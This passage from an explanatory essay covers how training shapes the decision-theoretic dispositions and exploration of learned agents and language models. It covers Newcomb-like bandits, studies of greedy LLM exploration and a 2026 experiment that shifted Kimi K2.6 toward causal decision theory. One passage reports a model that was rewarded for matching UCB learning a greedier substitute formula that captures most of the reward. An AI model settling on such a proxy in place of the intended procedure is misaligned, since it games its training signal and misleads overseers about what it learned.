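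If the overseer instead counts the money afterwards, its decision theory no longer matters, because it learns nothing more about the payoff from the action. An evidential agent expects 9 from one box and 2 from both, so it takes one. A causal agent expects 1 more from both boxes whatever they contain, so it takes both. Oesterheld proves that, in general, the overseer's theory determines the choice if the score depends only on the action, and the agent's theory does if the score depends only on the observed world.

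DPT training resembles the case in which the overseer sees only the action. The program chooses the label before the model acts, and the loss compares the model's output with that label, regardless of the reward that would follow. The standard used to choose labels therefore determines what the model learns, as in the two ways of labelling the invented bandit. Training on total reward, as in RL², is closer to the case in which the overseer counts the money. The result then depends on how the training method assigns credit, and the two policy-gradient calculations give opposite answers.

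The analogy has limits. Oesterheld assumes a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and deliberately maximises its score, whereas a deployed DPT receives no score and needn't be maximising anything. Oesterheld also leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Oesterheld recommends that the overseer score actions before observing their results if designers want it to settle questions of decision theory. These scores are less accurate, which may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and its results, the designer has to align both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories.

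### How little one-boxing reveals

Even when a model reliably takes one box, we don't know why. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) classifies decision theories by how they calculate expected value. EDT conditions on the action, and CDT intervenes on it. "Updateless" versions evaluate the whole decision rule, which gives an action for each possible observation, without updating on what the agent has observed. Functional decision theory (FDT) is updateless and treats the choice as setting what every copy of the agent's decision procedure does.

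MacDermott and colleagues compare these theories in two further problems. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing it full. In the other, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
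| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Labels from the ordinary Newcomb's problem can rule out CDT but can't distinguish between the other four theories. Updateless CDT takes one box in that problem because the policy causes the prediction. The policy-optimal labels in the invented bandit are therefore compatible with a causal theory that evaluates policies. Even labels from all three problems would not distinguish updateless EDT from FDT.

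The disposition a model inherits depends on the records as well as the labels. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an observer can estimate EDT's expected values by watching similar agents choose, but estimating CDT's requires assigning actions at random in a way the predictor can't foresee. In the invented bandit, suppose that half the recorded agents always take one box and the other half always take both. Taking one box then pays 10 and taking both pays 1. If every agent flips a coin instead, taking one box pays 5 on average and taking both pays 6. Agents take one box half the time in both sets of records. But a model that learned to predict rewards and picked the action with the higher prediction would take one box after training on the first set and both boxes after training on the second.

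Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, describes a learner of this kind, which repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems, and shows that this procedure leads to EDT. With records from the coin-flipping agents, the learner still follows the evidence, but an agent's individual choice carries no information about the policy behind it.

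*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Its reasoning therefore follows EDT, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues suggest these agents as a theoretical model for AI agents built on networks that jointly predict actions and observations.

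Joint prediction alone doesn't make a model evidential. Like Meulemans and colleagues' agents, GDPT makes joint predictions, because Chen and colleagues trained it to predict both actions and rewards. But GDPT samples the action it predicts, while those agents use their predictions to plan for reward.

### Whether the disposition can be calculated in advance

Someone who rejects the original argument can point out that all these dispositions could have been calculated before training. The probability of 0.7, the policy's value of 7.3 and the effect of each collector all follow from the labels, the loss, the task distribution, the readout rule, the collecting policy and what the predictor reads. A learned procedure that differs from its labels is still predictable if anyone with this information could have worked it out.

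This reply is correct about ideal models wherever the training data has coverage, including in some Newcomb-like environments that never appeared in training. Suppose a DPT is trained only on ordinary two-armed bandits, with varied payoffs and both arms treated alike, and is then deployed in the invented bandit. Each record of payouts it meets there could also have come from an ordinary bandit, so minimising the training loss determines its response. An ideal model starts with p = 0.5, which is worth 5.5, and then updates as though each arm's average payoff were fixed. It behaves like a posterior sampler with a false assumption about its environment, so we can predict its choices by simulation without attributing either decision theory to it.

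Real networks make errors, and how much reward an error loses depends on how the environment responds to it. In the invented bandit, a network that takes one box with probability 0.98 instead of 1 earns only 0.18 less per round. If the predictor filled the box only for agents whose probability was above 0.99, the box would always be empty for this network, which would earn 0.02 per round instead of 10, even though its error hardly shows in the training loss.

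The calculation does not determine what the deployed model will do on inputs unlike any in training. Suppose each input includes a marker that says whether a predictor is present, and the marker is off in every training example. Two networks could behave identically on every input with the marker off, and so have the same training loss, while one takes one box and the other takes both whenever the marker is on. Which network training produces would depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, which the proofs about loss minimisers do not cover. Adding examples with the marker on would remove the ambiguity, but someone would first have to decide which action to label as the best.

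## What carries over to large language models

Most of a large language model's training involves no label for the best action. In pretraining, the transformer learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text. Developers then usually train it further on example responses and by reinforcement learning. Only some of the reasoning used to predict a DPT's exploration applies to a model trained this way.

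### The derivation under different training

Large language models are pretrained with the same log loss as a DPT, so the ideal model still gives each continuation a probability equal to its share among the training texts that match the context. Lin and colleagues' formula also applies, with the writer of the text as the expert. The ideal model averages over everything the context doesn't specify, including who the writer is and what they knew. This average is posterior sampling only if the expert always takes the best action, but people also write down their habits, guesses and mistakes.

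Another problem arises when authors know more than they write down. Suppose the training text consists of diaries by people playing the earlier two-world bandit, where arm 2 is better in world A (40 per cent of cases) and arm 1 is better in world B. Half the diarists know which world they are in and always pull the better arm. The rest know only the odds and always pull arm 1, which has the higher expected payoff. An ideal predictor of these diaries gives arm 2 a probability of 0.20 on the first pull. If it samples arm 2, it pulls arm 2 in every later round, however often the arm fails, because the only diarists who pulled arm 2 knew it was better. If it samples arm 1, it never tries arm 2, because no diarist switched arms.

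As in DPT training, the right action varies across tasks that look the same, but here the variation leads the model to pick one action at random and not explore afterward. The diaries violate compliance, which leads to self-delusion. Other kinds of text, such as laboratory notebooks, would help more. A notebook shows someone learning from failures, and a model has to continue that learning to predict the next entry well, much as in algorithm distillation.

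A program draws the tasks used to train a DPT, so in simple cases we can compute the posterior that the network should match. For a large collection of text, an ideal prediction still exists in principle, but we can't compute it to find out how much a language model should explore in a game with five coloured buttons. Few documents record fifty rounds of such a game, and where the training text has no close match, the loss doesn't determine what the model will do.

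Reinforcement learning replaces the loss. The model produces its own text, and training makes high-scoring text more likely, so the argument about label shares no longer applies. Reinforcement learning can remove exploration or create it, depending on which rewards count towards the score. In the two-world bandit, for example, the best first pull is arm 1 if only one round counts and arm 2 if two rounds count.

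Language models can also write out their reasoning before naming an action. A model may then explore because it has reasoned that it should, even if its final choice involves no randomness.

### Early tests

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, none of which had special training for exploration. Each model read a description of a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Before each choice, the model received a record of its earlier choices and their results. The researchers tried 32 ways of presenting the task, but only some of them on GPT-4, because it was expensive to run.

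With the plainest presentation, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never returned to it in more than 60 per cent of its 20 runs of 500 rounds. The only set-up that worked well gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's presses and average reward. In 40 runs of 200 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the second half in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent when GPT-4 received the raw record instead of the summary, and 47 per cent for greedy choice.

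The successful set-up used a temperature of 0, so GPT-4 always gave its most probable answer. It therefore can't have explored as a DPT does, by sampling from a spread-out prediction. Its exploration more likely came from the hint and the written reasoning.

### Greed, names and gathering evidence

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied why such failures happen in Google's Gemma 2 models. In ten-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds, on average the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 arms and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. After about ten rounds, the models rarely tried a new arm.

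This happened even when the largest model was given a better method and used it to identify the right arm. When told to calculate UCB scores and act on them, it picked out the right arm in 87 per cent of its calculations. It pulled that arm in only 21 per cent of those cases. In 58 per cent, it pulled the arm that had performed best among those it had already tried.

The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in the record. When one arm dominated, the model chose it 96 per cent of the time, even if its rewards were low, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from pretraining. That would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that DPTs trained on expert-biased records behaved as though frequent pulls were a sign of a good arm. The same inference would often be right for human text, because people usually repeat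 actions that work.

The wording of a task can matter more than the record. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested three models on bandits whose arms paid 75, 50 and 25, and varied the arms' names. One version named them "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", another swapped "Highest" and "Lowest", and a third used random strings. The table shows regret in a clothing-recommendation task with no noise, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

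| Model | Accurate names | Random strings | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

UCB, which ignores names, had a regret of 0.15. Gemini usually came close to that, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the misleading names relied on general knowledge about clothing rather than an explicit ranking.

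The arms' names could mislead a Bayesian learner too, although Austin and colleagues count any influence of the names as a departure from choice based on rewards. If an arm called "Highest" had been the best in nearly every training task, an ideal DPT would pull it, receive 25, and expect "Lowest" to yield even less. On this reading, the models' priors suit ordinary language but fail in a task designed to mislead the models.

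The models also explored much more when the researchers lowered every reward by 100, although this left the gaps between arms unchanged. This result is harder to explain as sensible use of names. The models may have learned from text that a negative number usually means something has gone wrong.

In bandit tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model gathers too little evidence or misinterprets the evidence it has. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated these two problems with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, which earn no reward, and then has to name the unusual button. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

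An optimal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. The human participants succeeded in about 61 per cent, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced their losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Every model chose which buttons to press less well than the humans did. Greedy play can't explain this, because the optimal strategy in this game is to play greedily, by pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be the unusual one.

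These models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models explore. The experiments still show that a model can describe a good method without following it, and can interpret evidence well but gather it badly.

### Training language models to explore

Imitating a good algorithm works well, as the theory of algorithm distillation suggests. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on 32,000 runs of UCB, and the model's regret became comparable to UCB's. Training the same model on the rewards it earned increased the share of arms it tried by 12 per cent. Adding a reward for each untried arm raised that share further, from 50 to 70 per cent.

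*When Greedy Wins* (Sanxing Chen, Xiaoyin Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The trained versions practiced on newly drawn five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds and were tested on 64 bandits lasting 300 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB calculations. Another received the bandit's own rewards, and a third received a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's.

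| Agent | Share of pulls on the best arm | Runs in which the best arm never appears after round 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before this training | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained on bandit rewards | 79.8% | 1 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 5 of 64 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 2 of 64 |
| Greedy choice | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

The researchers warn that training makes the models more likely to abandon the best arm early. But the counts are small, and the difference between five runs and UCB's two could easily be chance. The reasoning of the model rewarded for matching UCB is better evidence. UCB adds a bonus of C√(log t / n) to an arm's average reward, where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the arm has been pulled, and C is a constant. In 98 per cent of its explanations, the model used C√(log(n + 1) / n) instead.

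The change removes UCB's protection against giving up on an arm. For an arm pulled three times, with C = 0.5, UCB's bonus grows from 0.50 in round 20 to 0.69 in round 300, so the agent eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus stays at 0.34 until the model pulls the arm again, which may never happen. Sanxing Chen and colleagues explain that later in a run, UCB itself mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a greedy model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB.

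This gap between target and procedure is unlike the one in DPTs. A DPT's exploration differs from each label but minimises the loss. Here, exact UCB would have earned the highest possible training reward, but the model learned a different procedure, so predicting its behaviour from the ideal policy would have been wrong.

Another approach rewards the model for what it achieves over several episodes, so, as with RL², the score includes later attempts that benefit from an early failure. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes one such method, LaMer, in which the model also writes reflections on the feedback it has received. The paper reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11 per cent in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 14 per cent in Minesweeper and 19 per cent in a simulated online shop.

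### Whether the models' predictions are Bayesian

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models' predictions about simple data have the martingale property described earlier.

In one experiment, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 results of a biased coin and had it generate many continuations. If a Bayesian believes that every flip has the same unknown chance of heads, their average forecast for flip 75 must equal their forecast for flip 51. The researchers compared each model's continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model.

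In runs of 25 invented coin flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common in runs of 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a text version about patients' symptoms and a disease. The largest GPT-3 model did better on the coin flips than its two successors, possibly because OpenAI had trained the successors to follow instructions and not only to predict text.

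Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but their tests support only the narrower claim that the models don't update like a Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant. A Bayesian who thought a coin's bias might drift could also fail these tests. Lists in ordinary text often change partway through, and nobody knows what prior a model should learn from them. The tests also concern forecasts, so even a model that passed might not choose its actions by posterior sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues later applied a martingale test to action probabilities, but in small DPT-style networks.

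### Training against copies of the same model

None of these experiments involves a choice on which causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) disagree. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) suggested that language models might come to follow CDT more generally if their training included environments where value learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. They also built DTBench, a benchmark that separately tests how well a model understands decision theory and records its attitudes. The attitudes part has 130 questions, and each answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

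In 2026, researchers tested the suggestion on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. They wrote 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player was another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and the score depends only on whether the poem mentions a river. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points, or 10 in some versions, and the cooperator loses 1.

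For each prompt, Kimi produced 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. Suppose k of the 16 answers cooperate and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 2. The scores are then

defecting: 2k / 15

cooperating: ((k − 1) − (16 − k)) / 15 = (2k − 17) / 15.

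A defecting answer always scores 17/15 (about 1.13) more than a cooperating one in the same group. With 12 cooperators, for example, a defecting answer scores 1.60 and a cooperating one 0.47, while the group's average is 0.75. Training therefore makes defection more likely whenever the group contains both kinds of answer, until all 16 defect. Each answer then scores 0, compared with 1 if all 16 had cooperated.

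The scoring rule has this effect because it compares answers while holding the rest of the group fixed. A policy that cooperates with probability p earns an average of p against itself, so comparing the payoffs of whole policies would have favoured cooperation. The two policy-gradient calculations for the invented Newcomb bandit differed in the same way.

After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT-only to CDT-only and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract.

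The change was smaller in some contexts. One DTBench question mentions a survey in which one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one, then asks which theory the model agrees with more. Kimi chose CDT in 12 per cent of answers before training and 25 per cent after.

The scoring rule rewarded defection, but defection isn't always a sign of CDT. The two instances sample their answers separately, so an evidential reasoner has to consider how much its own choice reveals about the model's tendency to cooperate. If it initially considers every probability of cooperating equally likely, it should expect the other instance to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. With the payoffs above, it expects 1/3 of a point from cooperating and 2/3 from defecting, so EDT also recommends defection. EDT recommends cooperation if the reasoner is confident enough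 that both instances will do the same thing.

Kimi's written reasoning offers a likely explanation of why its views moved towards CDT in particular. In a sample from the first step, Kimi wrote that an identical copy would make the same choice, and it cooperated. In a sample from the last step, it noted that the other player was a copy but wrote that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Reinforcement learning makes the whole text of a high-scoring answer more likely, including the argument, and Kimi could reuse that argument on questions about predictors or about decision theory itself. A matching run that rewarded cooperation would help test this explanation.

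The experiment shows that a disposition trained in one kind of game can spread to a model's stated views, in the direction that the reward favoured. In the training games, the model learned to do what the scoring rule rewarded, so this isn't a DPT-style divergence. The abstract questions were never part of training, so the reward didn't determine the model's answers to them. Those answers depend on how the network generalises, as in the earlier case of a marker that is off in every training example.

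The experiment also doesn't show that commercial training has this effect. The researchers chose a simple environment that would make the effect easy to observe, and they think it unlikely that developers train their models directly on dilemmas like these. More general multi-agent training could have a similar, perhaps much weaker, effect, and a developer might be able to reverse it with further training. The researchers also asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol their question about which decision theory is correct, 100 times each, and both models chose functional decision theory every time.
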